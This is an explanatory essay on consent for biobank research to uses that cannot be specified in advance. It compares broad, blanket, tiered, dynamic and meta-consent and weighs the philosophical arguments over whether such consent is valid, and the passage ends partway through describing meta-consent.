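# Broad, Blanket and Dynamic Consent to Uses That Cannot Be Specified in Advance

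## Why consent to unknown future uses is a problem

In 2006 a hypothetical woman of 45 gives blood to a biobank, a store of human samples and linked data kept for research, most of which has not yet been designed. She reads a leaflet, talks to a nurse and signs a form that also lets the biobank follow her medical records. In 2026 a university team working with a drug company measures several thousand proteins in her stored blood, matches them against twenty years of her records and trains a machine-learning model to predict who will develop dementia. The nurse could not have told her about this study, because the laboratory method was not ready and the company did not exist. Her position is ordinary for people whose blood or tissue is held in a research collection.

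Ethicists, lawyers and biobank managers have devised several forms of consent to ensure that a donor has agreed to later research, such as the 2026 study, or at least to make clear whether she has. Some ask her once for a wide permission, some let her choose the kinds of research she will allow, and some keep asking her for as long as she can answer. There is still dispute over whether agreeing to something nobody can describe is valid consent.

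### What consent does

Consent changes what other people may do. A surgeon who cuts into a patient without permission commits assault, but the same cut made with permission is treatment. Similarly, a homeowner's permission can be all that makes a visitor a guest rather than a trespasser. In both cases, a person waives a right over their body or home for a particular act by a particular person, so that act no longer wrongs them.

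Consent therefore permits only the acts within its scope. Consent to an operation on the left knee does not permit an operation on the right one. A person also seems to need some idea of an act to decide whether it falls within that scope, which is a problem for a donor asked to consent to uses that cannot be specified in advance.

The donor is asked to consent both to having her blood drawn and to having it used two decades later. Nobody doubts that she can consent to the blood draw. The later use does not touch her body, but the World Medical Association's *WMA Declaration of Taipei on Ethical Considerations regarding Health Databases and Biobanks* (2016) holds that autonomy, privacy and confidentiality entitle people to control how others use their data and biological material. Strangers may learn things about her that she would rather keep to herself, and a leak could expose her to an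 employer or a relative. Even without a leak, her blood may be used in a project that she would have refused to help.

### The conditions of consent, and the experiment behind them

A signature counts as valid consent only under certain conditions. The person must have the capacity to decide, which an unconscious patient lacks, and must choose voluntarily, without threats or undue pressure. Researchers must disclose the facts that matter to her choice, and she must understand them. She must also stay free to withdraw. Ethicists' lists differ slightly (some treat withdrawal as a right that comes with consent, not as a condition of it), but these five items recur.

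Consent rules come from a history of experiments on people who could not refuse. In 1947 the judges who tried Nazi physicians for experiments on prisoners set out the principles now known as the Nuremberg Code. *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research* (Rothstein, Rajasekaran and Dove, 2025) quotes its rule that the subject should be "at liberty to bring the experiment to an end" on reaching a state where continuing seems impossible. That rule is for someone taking part in an experiment, who can feel what the researchers are doing and tell them to stop.

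The World Medical Association, a federation of national medical associations, adopted the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964 and has amended it ten times since, counting two notes of clarification. The current text (World Medical Association, 2024) ties consent closely to a single study. Researchers must describe each study in a protocol, and an ethics committee (in the US, an institutional review board or IRB) must approve that protocol before the research begins. Each participant must then be told about the study's aims, methods, expected benefits and possible risks, the researcher's qualifications, the sources of funding and any conflicts of interest. The physician may ask for the participant's agreement only after making sure that she has understood, and she has to know that she can refuse, or withdraw at any time, without reprisal.

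A researcher who has a protocol can meet the duty of disclosure by explaining it in plain language, because the document that the ethics committee approves contains the facts the participant needs. Without a protocol, the researcher has very little to explain.

The donor meets some of the conditions, since in 2006 she was a competent adult and nobody pressured her. She understood what the leaflet told her, but even a careful nurse could not have told her the aims, methods, funder or risks of the dementia study. The right to withdraw looks like her best remaining safeguard, but it protects her from a use she dislikes only if she learns about it.

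Rothstein and colleagues point out that withdrawal from a biobank is in practice an opt-out that the individual has to initiate. Few people are likely to remember, years later, that they allowed a biobank unlimited access to their future records, or to realise that they can end that access. Withdrawal may also become impossible, because a biobank that has irreversibly cut the link between a donor and her sample can no longer find the sample to remove it.

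### Where biobanks depart from the pattern

Rothstein and colleagues describe research consent as having developed for small, simple, immediate studies. It recorded what a person understood at one moment about one project, but biobanks keep material so that many later projects can use it. *From Donor to Discovery and Diagnosis* (Neamțu, Barna and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 count that traced 2,663 biobanks through more than 228,000 articles, or about 86 articles each. The average surely combines a few giant collections with many small ones, but even a modest biobank may serve dozens of projects with different aims. The same count found that 41% of the publications that used a biobank did not cite it, so a donor trying to find out how her blood had been used would miss much of the record.

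The collections also differ in how people come to be in them. Neamțu and colleagues distinguish population biobanks, which recruit broadly and store large quantities of fluids and data, from hospital biobanks, which keep tissue left over from diagnosis and treatment. People choose to donate to a population biobank, whereas a patient whose tumour goes into a hospital collection came to have it removed and may hardly have thought about research. Some newer collections hold living cells and organoids (small tissue models grown from a patient's cells). These can multiply indefinitely, so the sample may never run out and the question of how it may be used may stay open.

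Consent to unknown future uses is also a problem because the donor's life changes, as well as the research. Rothstein and colleagues describe a healthy 25-year-old who lets researchers see current and future health records and thinks little of it. Over the years, the records come to include mental illness, substance use, a sexually transmitted infection or domestic violence, and the same person might well refuse if asked again. Similarly, when the 45-year-old donor signed in 2006, neither she nor the biobank knew what her file would hold at 65. Even if the nurse had been able to describe the dementia study, the donor would have been agreeing to disclose facts about herself that she could not yet know.

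They propose that US health privacy rules limit access to identifiable future records to a fixed period, such as five years, after which the biobank must ask again. They expect researchers to object that some donors will have moved away and others will say no. If the biobank could not find a donor, they answer, it would keep the samples and older records and lose only the new entries. For donors who refuse, they offer no way to limit the loss of data, but argue that a participant's freedom to stop outweighs the scientific value of her staying. That loss would hurt a biobank meant to follow people into old age, because the missing entries would be the late ones, where most dementia appears.

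### The international texts that accept consent to future research

International bodies have responded to these problems by changing what donors must be told, not by ruling out biobanks. The 2024 Declaration of Helsinki requires physicians to obtain consent for the collection, storage and "foreseeable secondary use" of samples and identifiable data, where secondary use means any use other than the one they were collected for. The word "foreseeable" excludes the dementia study. For collections meant for "multiple and indefinite uses", it refers readers to the Declaration of Taipei, which the association first adopted in 2002 and rewrote in 2016.

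Taipei has one rule for each situation. Where researchers collect material for a given project, paragraph 11 calls for specific consent on the Helsinki model. Where they collect it for many uses that they cannot yet name, paragraph 12 makes consent valid only if the person has heard about:

- the purpose of the collection, the nature of the material and the risks of storing and using it;
- the rules of access, the protection of privacy and the governance arrangements;
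- the procedures for returning results, including incidental findings;
- the loss of any chance to follow or withdraw the material once it is non-identifiable;
- her rights and, where they apply, commercial use, intellectual property and transfer to other institutions or countries.

Unlike the Helsinki list, this one does not include the aims and methods of any study. The donor instead learns who may use the store, under what rules, and who is answerable. The World Medical Association adds protections that apply after she has signed. She may ask for information about her data and its use. She may also change her consent or withdraw, but only for future uses. An ethics committee must approve the use of the material and check whether the original consent is sufficient for the planned research. Under Taipei, then, much of what Helsinki requires before the donor signs happens afterwards, without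 her involvement.

The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which the World Health Organization and UNESCO founded in 1949, reached a similar position in the 2016 revision of its ethical guidelines. CIOMS accepts broad consent as an alternative to specific consent because nobody can describe the research when the donor gives the sample, but only if there is proper governance. It sharply distinguishes broad consent from blanket consent, which sets no restriction on future use. An ethics committee has to see the protocol of every later study and confirm that it falls within the scope the donor agreed to. If it does not, the researchers have to ask her for consent again (re-consent). RAPS's *ethical guidelines for human research revised*, a news item from a society of regulatory professionals, quotes a commentary on the revision: "Broad informed consent in essence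 is consent for governance." The commentators reasoned that good governance substitutes for the control the individual gives up. How well it does so depends on the committees, which a donor can hardly judge in advance either.

For tissue left over from treatment, CIOMS goes further and allows an opt-out, under which a hospital may store and use the material unless the patient objects. Patients must know that the procedure exists and that they can withdraw, receive enough information, and have a genuine chance to say no. CIOMS doubts that an opt-out is appropriate when the research carries more than minimal risk, creates immortal cell lines, uses eggs or sperm, or involves especially vulnerable patients.

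None of these texts is law. The World Medical Association is revising the Declaration of Taipei because of advances in artificial intelligence, genomics and the movement of data across borders, according to its *Advancing Equity and Ethical Governance in Health Data and Biobanks* (2026). Expert meetings took place in Taipei, São Paulo and Vatican City between December 2025 and June 2026. The association scheduled a fourth for Oslo in September, on the tension between consent, the common good and trust in public authorities (*The Fourth Open Expert Meeting*, 2026).

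### Seven models of consent

The international texts describe broad consent more fully than any other model. The models differ in how much the donor decides herself and in what happens when she does not respond. What happens then matters because most donors, most of the time, are not in touch with the biobank. The last column of the table covers donors who enrol and then say nothing more.

| Model | What the person decides | When | Who decides the rest | If the person is silent |
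|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific consent | Whether to take part in one described study | Before that study starts | Nobody: a further study needs a new consent, or an ethics committee's waiver | The sample stays out of other studies |
| Broad consent | Whether to allow a stated range of future research, under stated limits and oversight | Once, at collection | Ethics committees and data access committees, study by study | Use continues within the range |
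| Blanket consent | Whether to allow any future use, with no limits | Once, at collection | Whoever holds the collection | Use continues, whatever it is |
| Tiered consent | Which categories of use to allow | Once, at collection, by ticking options | Committees, within the ticked categories | The ticks stand, and the other categories stay closed |
| Meta-consent | How, and for which kinds of use, she wants to be asked | In advance | Committees, for the kinds of use that she leaves to them; she decides the others when asked | Her earlier choice governs; if she made none, the scheme's default applies |
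| Dynamic consent | Which uses to allow, as the biobank tells her of them | Repeatedly, through a digital platform | Committees, which still review each study | Depends on the platform's default: her last choice stands, or the new use waits |
| Open consent | Whether to release her data to the public with no promise of privacy | Once, before release | Anyone who obtains the data | The data stay public |

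A data access committee decides which researchers may use a collection and for what purposes. Its work overlaps with that of the ethics committee, and at some biobanks researchers have to satisfy both.

Suppose the donor has not written to the biobank since 2006. If she gave specific consent to a diabetes study, the dementia team has to find her or persuade an ethics committee to waive consent. If she gave broad consent to "health-related research", a committee will probably conclude that dementia prediction qualifies, although the drug company's part could be a problem if her form mentioned only universities. Blanket consent sets no limit for a committee to apply. A tiered form would help if it had a box for brain disease, but people also drew up those boxes in 2006, and probably none of them thought of one for training a commercial prediction model. A dynamic platform would send her a message,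 perhaps to an email address she stopped using in 2011. If she had chosen open consent, the team could download her data without telling anyone.

If she had died in 2020, the models would differ even more. Any scheme that requires her answer would make her sample permanently unavailable unless a committee stepped in. Under broad consent, research could continue if the form allowed it, as UK Biobank's does by extending the permission "even after my incapacity or death".

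## The argument over whether consent to unspecified uses is valid

Critics of broad consent deny that a form like UK Biobank's gives researchers valid permission for studies that nobody had designed when the donor signed. Their objection has four steps:

1. Consent to the use of a person's tissue or data is valid only if it is informed.
2. When a donor signs a broad consent form, nobody knows what the later uses will be.
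3. To be informed about a use, a person has to know what that use is.
4. Her consent to the later uses is therefore not informed, and so it is not valid.

By this argument, the woman who gave blood in 2006 validly consented to the blood draw but not to the 2026 dementia study. Critics seldom spell out step 3 because it is clearly true of a drug trial, where a volunteer has to know which drug she will take. It is less clearly true of a stored sample, and most defenders of broad consent attack the argument at this step.

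### The critics' case

Mikkelsen, Gjerris and colleagues defend a version of broad consent in *Broad consent for biobanks is best* (2019). They count the philosopher of medicine Bjørn Hofmann, who wrote *Broadening consent—and diluting ethics?* (2009), among the critics who think donors learn too little about the projects that will use their donations. These critics suspect that researchers found specific consent impractical, asked for something broader and still called it consent. Defenders have sometimes encouraged this suspicion by pointing to the small risks and large benefits of biobank research. Those may be good reasons to do the research, but they don't make donors better informed. If they were enough to justify less informed consent, they would also go a long way towards justifying research without any consent.

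Vilhjálmur Árnason, an Icelandic philosopher, reached a milder conclusion from much the same starting point. In 2004, writing about deCODE genetics' plan to gather Icelanders' health records in a national database, he argued that consent becomes less informed as it becomes more general, so "informed consent" is a misleading name for agreement to research that nobody has yet foreseen. But he did not want the database to seek informed consent for everything, and proposed a written authorisation given after hearing general information about the database. He thus accepts that such permission is not informed, but denies that it always has to be (step 1).

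Timothy Caulfield, a Canadian professor of health law, has shifted the dispute from how much donors are told to how much control they keep. Neil Manson (2019), in *The ethics of biobanking*, quotes his view that autonomy in biobanking is largely a matter of keeping control over something that touches personal integrity. Caulfield and two co-authors argued in 2003 that a donor has a continuing right to control her health information and that a broad form gives her no meaningful way to exercise that right. Another critic, Shickle, compared donors who give blanket consent to parents who give up a child for adoption and lose any say in its future. Manson points out that the objection about control would stand even if broad consent counted as informed, which makes it harder to answer than the objection that donors are told too little.

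Caulfield and Murdoch (2017), in *Genes, cells, and biobanks*, added that biobanks have been built while the question of consent remains unsettled. A McGill University team that reviewed Canadian law concluded that broad consent, though ubiquitous, does not seem to meet the legal and ethical requirements for information. A 2012 analysis of the literature, ethics policies and opinion data found no consensus on consent outside the community of biobank researchers. Caulfield and Murdoch also dispute the practical argument against asking participants about each study. UK Biobank recruited 500,000 people between 2006 and 2010, and asking each of them about each study would once have been impractical, but electronic contact keeps getting cheaper. Their article is better evidence about the state of opinion than about whether broad consent is valid, because they decline to say what the law ought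 to be, and disagreement about an argument does not show who is right.

In their 2011 work on biobanks, the philosophers Heather Widdows and Sean Cordell argue that bioethics focuses too narrowly on the individual and so overlooks the communities that donors belong to. If they are right, giving donors more information would not solve the whole problem, because a donor shares much of her genome with her sister and cannot waive her sister's privacy.

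### What the information is for

Whether step 3 is true depends on why consent has to be informed, and there is more than one answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* lists seven main rationales: protection, autonomy, the prevention of abusive conduct, trust, self-ownership, non-domination and personal integrity. Dickert, Eyal and colleagues (2017) likewise argue that respect for autonomy is only one of several ethical functions of consent.

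These rationales for consent call for different information. If consent is meant to protect the donor, she needs to know how seriously she could be harmed. If it is meant to sustain trust, she needs to know who will hold her blood and whether they keep their word. If it is meant to protect her integrity, she may need to know what a study is for, since even a safe study could offend her convictions. Defenders of broad consent tend to have protection and trust in mind, while critics are often thinking of integrity and control, which partly explains why the two sides fail to address each other's arguments.

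### Safeguards in place of knowledge

In an early reply in *The Lancet Oncology* in 2006, the Swedish ethicist Mats Hansson and his colleagues argued that broad consent is valid if the biobank handles personal information safely, donors can withdraw, and an ethics committee approves every new study. They also claimed that banning broad consent would respect autonomy less than accepting it, because a ban would stop people from giving a permission they want to give.

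None of the three safeguards tells the donor anything about the dementia study, so they cannot make her informed about it. They do weaken the demand that she be informed in that way (step 1), because she loses less by not knowing if a committee screens the risks and she can leave. The separate point about autonomy is a good answer to anyone who wants to forbid broad consent for the donor's own sake. It is a weaker answer to Hofmann, who can reply that a donor may want to give informed consent without being in a position to do so.

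### Deciding who will decide

Mark Sheehan, an Oxford ethicist, rejected step 3 in two 2011 articles. In his view, forms of consent differ in the kind of choice a person makes, and the information she needs depends on that choice. A diner who orders a particular dish needs to know what is in it. A diner who asks the waiter to bring whatever the kitchen does best doesn't need to know what she will eat, but she does need to know what kind of restaurant she is in, roughly what the meal will cost and whether the cook has heard about her allergy. Similarly, a biobank donor decides how other people will make later decisions about her blood, and a nurse can fully inform her about that.

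Boers, van Delden and Bredenoord (2015) expressed the same idea in the title of their paper, *Broad Consent Is Consent for Governance*, and commentators on the CIOMS guidelines have since taken up the phrase. Manson gives more detail in *The Biobank Consent Debate*, describing recent proposals as consent to a complex framework of rules that protects the donor's interests, with independent monitoring. A workshop at the US National Institutes of Health, which Grady, Eckstein and colleagues (2015) report in *Broad Consent For Research With Biological Samples*, ended with a similar proposal that combined broad consent at the start with oversight of later research and, where feasible, continuing information for donors.

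Consent to governance seems to me the best answer to the critics' original argument, though biobanks may not welcome one consequence of it. The donor agrees to the arrangements that the nurse describes. If new managers replace the ethics committee or sell the collection ten years later, those arrangements no longer exist, and the biobank has to ask her again. Although the donor knows that a committee will decide, she cannot know whether its members in 2026 will share the outlook of those who sat in 2006.

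### Waiving a rule

In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), the philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill argue that consent waives a particular duty that others owe a person, so she needs the information that bears on that waiver. They reject the view that consent becomes valid once a researcher has given a participant enough facts. On this account, the donor of 2006 waives the rule against using her blood for anything beyond what she came for, so that approved scientists can do health research. She has to understand that, but she does not have to understand protein measurement, because the laboratory method does not change which rule she has waived.

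In *The ethics of biobanking*, Manson adds an argument against step 2, the claim that nobody knows the later uses. He argues that all consent covers types of action by types of people. A volunteer in an ordinary trial agrees to blood tests by a hospital's research staff, and nobody asks for her consent again when one researcher replaces another. In the same way, a donor can permit a known type of research without being able to list the instances. Manson wonders whether people's intuitions would have been different if the model had been called "restricted consent".

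The logical point is sound, so breadth does not rule out consent in principle, but any particular form may still be too broad. The blood tests in a trial are alike in every respect a volunteer is likely to care about, whereas "health-related research" covers a diabetes study, a commercial prediction model and a method for choosing embryos. People who gladly help with one of these may refuse another. Manson says that the dispute over what counts as informed consent soon reaches an impasse, with each side relying on its intuitions, and he turns to Caulfield's claim about control.

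Manson agrees with Caulfield that people have a right to control how their bodies and personal information are used. He compares it to owning a camera. Nobody may use the camera without the owner's permission, and she decides who uses it, when and for what. She can also set conditions, such as keeping it out of the rain. Similarly, a patient who lets a clinician take blood for a diagnosis has not allowed the clinician to make art with it. But Manson distinguishes this power to permit uses from a power to command them, so a donor cannot order the biobank to study the disease that interests her.

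Manson then argues that a biobank does not violate a donor's right by asking her to exercise it once, on fixed terms. If a friend asks to borrow a car on Sunday to visit a sick relative, and explains that she will make no other plans if the answer is yes, an owner who agrees has undertaken not to change her mind in a way that would wreck the trip. Promises work the same way, and nobody thinks that a promise violates the freedom of the person who makes it. Ordinary research consent is also a matter of accepting or refusing. A volunteer asked for four blood samples may decline, or withdraw later, but cannot insist on giving only two. Donors may prefer finer control, but Manson says a biobank does not wrong them by failing to offer it, just as it does not wrong them by failing to offer a free laptop. Segerdahl (2016) reports a similar distinction, from a critique of dynamic consent, between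 respecting a person's right to decide and empowering her.

The laptop comparison is weak because a laptop has nothing to do with the right that the donor is exercising. The car is a better example, but it persuades largely because of details that a biobank lacks. The car's owner knows where it is going, gets it back on Sunday night, and has committed to only one errand on one day. The donor's commitment may continue after her death.

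### Deep broad consent

Mikkelsen and colleagues think both sides have measured broad consent against the wrong standard. A consent process should cover harms that are severe enough and likely enough to matter. Researchers don't warn volunteers about traffic accidents on the way to the test centre, for example. In a study of treadmill exercise, the relevant harms come from the study itself and might include an injury or an infection after a muscle biopsy. Once a biobank has a donor's blood, physical risk is minimal. The remaining hazards are a leak of personal information and research that goes against the donor's values.

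The likelihood of a leak depends on the biobank's security, sharing rules and competence, and hardly at all on whether a project concerns diabetes or dementia. The nurse in 2006 could therefore describe the main risk of harm quite well. Information about a single study would not have helped much, because it would have been mostly about the project's aims, not the biobank. This contradicts step 3 as far as risk is concerned.

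Mikkelsen and colleagues then set three criteria for any model of consent. The information criterion requires that people be told about the relevant risks and benefits, especially the informational ones. The value criterion requires that they be able to judge whether the research fits their values and decide accordingly. The duration criterion requires protection throughout participation, with a real chance to reconsider and a usable right to withdraw. Broad consent does well on information, partly because a biobank that asks only once can spend time face to face with each donor. It falls short on values and duration because donors' convictions and research methods change, and people forget that they took part.

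They propose making broad consent "deep" by adding two requirements. First, for every new study, the biobank or an ethics board must decide whether the study falls within the scope of the consent, separately from the rest of ethical review. To make this possible, the consent form must name the biobank's core values and the areas of research it excludes, and reviewers must keep minority views in mind. Second, the biobank must tell all living, competent participants at regular intervals, perhaps once a year, what it has done and what it plans. Under the terms of the form, the consent would no longer be valid if the biobank stopped sending these updates.

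Mikkelsen and colleagues admit that the proposal has drawbacks. A firm scope will exclude some studies that donors would have approved if asked about each one. Because reviewers judge studies without consulting individual donors, some donors will still be included in research they reject. Regular news may tire participants until they leave, though a newsletter is easier to ignore than a request for a decision. Mikkelsen and colleagues reply that only specific consent protects donors better against unwelcome research, and that it has worse problems.

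They also concede a good deal to Hofmann and Caulfield by holding that broad consent without the two additions does not protect donors adequately. If so, the critics are right about any biobank that collected donors' signatures and then told them nothing more, even if they are wrong about the model.

### Broad or blanket

Most defenders of broad consent say they are not defending blanket consent, but some papers use the two terms for nearly the same arrangement. In a US survey reported in *Understanding the Public's Reservations about Broad Consent and Study-By-Study Consent*, "blanket consent" meant consent to any future project, with a committee checking each one for social benefit and protection of the donor's privacy. *'It is an entrustment'*, an article on genomic research in sub-Saharan Africa, uses "broad consent" to mean consent to future research "of any kind at any time", with appropriate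 governance in place.

The argument involves two separate questions, whether anyone reviews later uses and whether the donor's permission rules any uses out. Blanket consent in the strict sense, as CIOMS uses the term, has neither review nor limits. The hard case is an arrangement with review but no limits on the kind of research. A committee can then ask whether a project is safe and worthwhile, but it cannot do the checking that Mikkelsen and colleagues call essential, because the donor's consent sets no scope to compare the project with.

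One argument for blanket consent in the strict sense is that people may give things away outright. Someone who leaves a coat at a charity shop has no complaint about who wears it, so an adult who understands what she is doing could surely give away a tube of blood on the same terms. But the blood still carries information about her. Laboratories can learn more from it every year, and if the biobank follows her medical records, it keeps collecting information about her after the donation. Shickle's comparison with adoption fits this better than the coat does, and no country lets parents hand over a child to whoever asks, for any purpose.

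David Wendler, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, recommended a single general consent in *One-time general consent for research on biological samples* (2006), arguing that studies of people's views supported it. In 2013 he distinguished broad from blanket consent in a short piece, *Broad versus Blanket Consent for Research with Human Biological Samples*. He was responding to an article by Tom Tomlinson, an American bioethicist, on a kind of interest that research protections tend to miss.

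### Objections to harmless uses

Wendler reads Tomlinson's *Respecting Donors to Biobank Research* (2013) as arguing that protections for research participants rest on too narrow an idea of their interests. Rules and committees mostly protect welfare interests, such as health, privacy, money and reputation. Donors also have non-welfare interests, which are moral, religious or cultural concerns about what their donation helps to bring about, even when it cannot hurt them. A Catholic donor may object to research on abortion methods, and a pacifist may object to military work, although the research would harm neither of them.

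In *The moral concerns of biobank donors*, De Vries, Tomlinson and colleagues object that consent to any research a biobank authorises ignores donors' moral concerns. These concerns are not rare. Caulfield and Murdoch cite a 2016 study in which 68% of people would give blanket consent, but only 55% would if companies might use the samples for patents and profit.

Non-welfare interests restore step 3 where Mikkelsen and colleagues had weakened it. A donor needs to know about the store to judge the danger of a leak, but she needs to know what a study is for to judge whether she will be helping a cause she thinks wicked. She cannot learn that from a description of security or committees. Sheehan's reply still holds, since the donor may choose to let others decide about that as well. But she should know that she is handing over this decision too, and a leaflet that discusses only privacy leaves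 that out.

A donor is doing a favour, and someone who asks a favour usually has reason to mention what the other person would mind, even if one sample among half a million makes little difference to any result. Taxpayers also pay for policies they detest, but unlike donors they have no choice. Writing the most common objections into the consent form is a fairly easy way to respect them, though it helps only with objections that somebody thought of in advance. *Incorporating Exclusion Clauses into Informed Consent for Biobanking* (Master and Resnik, 2013) discusses this approach for participants who want to keep their samples out of certain projects.

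### Surgeons and executors

Step 3 is false as a general principle about consent, because outside research it would invalidate authorisations that hardly anyone thinks are invalid. A patient agrees to an exploratory operation, and the surgeon decides what to remove once she can see inside. A man appoints an executor, who after his death sells his house to a buyer he never met, at a price he never heard. Neither the patient nor the man could have described in advance the acts they authorised.

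But the surgeon and the executor work for the person who authorised them. The surgeon is trying to make the patient well, and the executor has to follow the will and answer to the heirs and, if necessary, a court. A biobank serves research, and through it many other people; as Manson stresses, it does not work for the participant. Even decent staff may have reasons to interpret the scope of consent broadly, because doing so allows more research. Research ethics requires fuller disclosure than everyday life does, partly because an experimenter wants something from the subject that a doctor, ideally, does not want from a patient.

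Even a loyal delegate's discretion has limits. A surgeon who finds an inflamed appendix may remove it, but the consent form doesn't protect her if she also sterilises the patient because she thinks the patient would benefit. Patients give surgeons discretion for a few hours and over one problem, whereas biobank donors give much longer and wider discretion to someone with less reason to put them first. Delegation to strangers with other goals can still be valid, as the borrowed car shows, but something has to make up for the missing loyalty.

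### When the delegate is unfaithful, the harm unlimited or the exit closed

Defenders of broad consent rely on committees, safe storage and withdrawal, and each of these can fail. The simplest failure is that someone trusted to act for participants does not honour their choices. Police forces now search consumer DNA databases for relatives of unidentified suspects, although some companies forbid these searches. *Investigative genetic genealogy practices warranting policy attention*, a 2025 study, polled a panel in rounds. More participants gave top priority to police disregard of database users' consent choices than to any other practice. Of the 31 people in the second round, 27 opposed such disregard and two strongly favoured it.

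A breach of this kind does not show that the users' consent was invalid, because they never consented to police searches. For Manson and O'Neill, the police committed a wrong by acting without permission, like using the camera in the rain. Consent to governance is more fragile because it depends almost entirely on the donor's trust in the delegate. If the committee rarely refuses anything, or nobody checks what researchers do after they receive the data, the donor has agreed to a protection that does not exist.

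The *Webinar report* describes a July 2020 webinar held by the H3Africa consortium, which supports genomic research in Africa, where 128 ethics committee members, researchers and others discussed whether companies may have access to samples when the broad consent does not mention it. A committee that has to interpret such an omission is making a decision for the donor rather than applying hers. Neamțu and colleagues describe the controversy in 2024 and 2025 over UK Biobank data reaching research on embryo screening and research close to insurance, which did not match the therapeutic purpose that donors had heard about. Donors also care a great deal about who the delegate is. Of 1,201 Albertans in a survey that Caulfield and Murdoch cite, 45.1% had a great deal of trust in university-funded researchers, while 6% had as much in biobank research by industry. Permission that a donor gives to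 university-funded researchers therefore does not obviously extend to industry.

Harm without a known limit causes a different problem. Someone who lends a camera knows that she risks losing only the camera. People may also consent to grave dangers, as volunteers in early drug trials do, provided they can form a fair idea of the worst outcome. People who give genetic data may not be able to, because they cannot change their genomes after a leak and nobody knows what others will be able to learn from them in thirty years. Caulfield and Murdoch report one leak, a 2017 intrusion at the Emory Clinic in Georgia, that exposed the information of 79,930 people.

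The debate over police use of consumer genetic tests is about whether customers validly consented to that use. *Recreational Genetic Databases, Artificial Intelligence, and Forensic Genetics* (2026) describes a liberal view, that adults who accepted terms allowing such use have consented, and a restrictive view, that they could not in practice have anticipated the consequences and that the contracts were long and opaque. An intermediate proposal would require separate, revocable consent to forensic use, but it still leaves out customers' relatives, who agreed to nothing. Mikkelsen and colleagues' claim that a nurse can explain informational risk is therefore true only while the biobank keeps that risk roughly as she described it. Her description is no longer accurate if the biobank links new records, shares data more widely or lets identifiable copies out.

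The third failure is that participants often cannot make full use of their right to withdraw. Hansson's reply depends on this right, and nearly everyone supports it, but the literature covered in *Ethical aspects of human biobanks* (2011) shows no agreement on what a participant can withdraw, or at what stage of a study. The dementia team can destroy the donor's remaining blood, but it cannot easily remove what its model has already learned from her data. A donor who has heard nothing since 2006 has also had nothing to prompt her to withdraw.

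The car owner in Manson's example could not withdraw her permission during the one Sunday it lasted, but her consent was still valid. This suggests that the right to withdraw matters more the longer a permission lasts and the less the person can foresee. A doner who permits five years of cancer research at one hospital, with no linked records, may reasonably give up that right. Someone who consents to all health research, during her life and after her death, has much more reason to keep it.

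What survives is a weaker claim than either side began with. A person can validly consent to uses that nobody can yet describe, provided she knows that this is what she is doing and three conditions hold:

- **Bounded harm.** She can grasp the worst that the permitted uses might do to her, and whoever holds the material keeps them within that limit.
- **A faithful delegate.** The people who decide after her keep to the scope and purposes she heard about. Someone independent can check them, and they ask her again when the scope runs out or the arrangements change.
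- **A real exit.** She hears enough to notice when she would want to leave, and leaving stops later uses. The shorter and narrower the permission, the less of this she needs.

The 2006 donor probably meets the first condition if her biobank never released identifiable data. The second depends on whether anyone told her that companies might take part, and the third on whether anyone wrote to her in the following twenty years. A donor with a moral objection is in a weaker position because her objection is not about harm, so a limit on harm does not address it. Even a faithful committee cannot respect her conviction if she had no room to record it on the form.

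## Tiered consent and meta-consent

A tiered consent form gives a donor with a moral objection somewhere to record it, because she ticks only the categories of use she allows. The categories can sort research by subject, by the material it needs, or by who will carry it out. The woman who gave blood in 2006 might have filled in a form like this invented one:

| Category | Her answer in 2006 |
|---|---|
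| Research on cancer | Yes |
| Research on heart disease and diabetes | Yes |
| Research on diseases of the brain | Yes |
| Research on reproduction and embryos | No |
| Genetic analysis of my sample | Yes |
| Use of my medical records | Yes |
| Use by universities abroad | Yes |
| Use by companies | No |

Tiered consent lets a donor allow her samples to be used in cancer research but not in embryo selection, which a single broad permission does not. It can also record whether she accepts commercial use, so a committee that later receives a request from a company does not have to guess. Tiered consent is better than plain broad consent at matching research to a donor's values, provided that somebody foresaw the use she objects to.

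### Where the boxes fail

The boxes on the consent form do not fully cover the dementia study of 2026. She allowed research on brain disease and the use of her records but refused use by companies, and a university is running this study with a drug company. If the company receives her data, her refusal excludes her. If it only pays for the work, or receives a finished model and no individual records, the committee has to decide whether that counts as use by a company. The study also measures proteins, which is not genetic analysis, so no box covers that part.

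If the biobank had added a box for "any other health research", donors could still have chosen only among uses that people could already describe. A donor who ticked the box would have given broad consent to everything the form's designers failed to think of, while one who left it empty would have refused every new kind of study, including some she would have been glad to join.

A biobank that uses tiered consent also has to keep track of donors' answers. Eight yes-or-no boxes allow 256 combinations, and a biobank of half a million people would hold four million answers. Each sample and data file has to stay linked to its donor's answers, even after the biobank shares it with other institutions. A study may also require several boxes. Suppose it requires three, and 80% of donors tick each one. About 51% of donors can take part if refusals are unrelated, but 80% can if the same people refuse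 all three. Researchers then have to ask whether the remaining donors resemble those who were excluded.

Ticked answers also go out of date. In 2026 the biobank treats her answers as her current wishes, although she gave them at 45, perhaps before a parent developed dementia or before she read about a data leak. *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* (van Gils-Schmidt, Hinrichsen and colleagues, 2025), a German interview study, also notes in its background discussion that a broad consent in Europe may last up to 30 years, during which laws, scientific values and research practices can all change radically. Ticking boxes doesn't prevent this, and may make the problem harder to notice, because a precise old answer looks more reliable than a vague one.

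### Choosing how to be asked

Thomas Ploug of Aalborg University and Søren Holm of the University of Manchester have proposed that people choose the manner of asking as well as the uses. They call this meta-consent. Ploug and Holm (2017), in *Eliciting meta consent for future secondary research use of health data*, start from a dilemma. Asking people about every project burdens researchers, and it may also teach people to answer out of habit, which defeats the purpose of asking. Asking once leaves people without a say in projects they might care about. Since people differ in how much they want to be asked, Ploug and Holm would let each person decide, in these steps:

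1. The scheme explains which data the health service holds about her and what kinds of research might use them.
2. She learns about four modes of consent: researchers ask her each time (specific consent), ask her rarely, about broad categories of research (broad consent), always have permission (blanket consent), or never have it (blanket refusal).
3. She assigns one mode to each kind of data, such as patient records or samples, and to each kind of research, such as public or commercial.
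4. She sees an estimate of how many requests her choices will bring and how far they will limit research, and then confirms or changes them.
5. When researchers propose a project, the system looks up her settings and sends her a request if they call for one.
6. She can revise the settings whenever she likes, and the scheme reminds her at regular intervals to look at them again.

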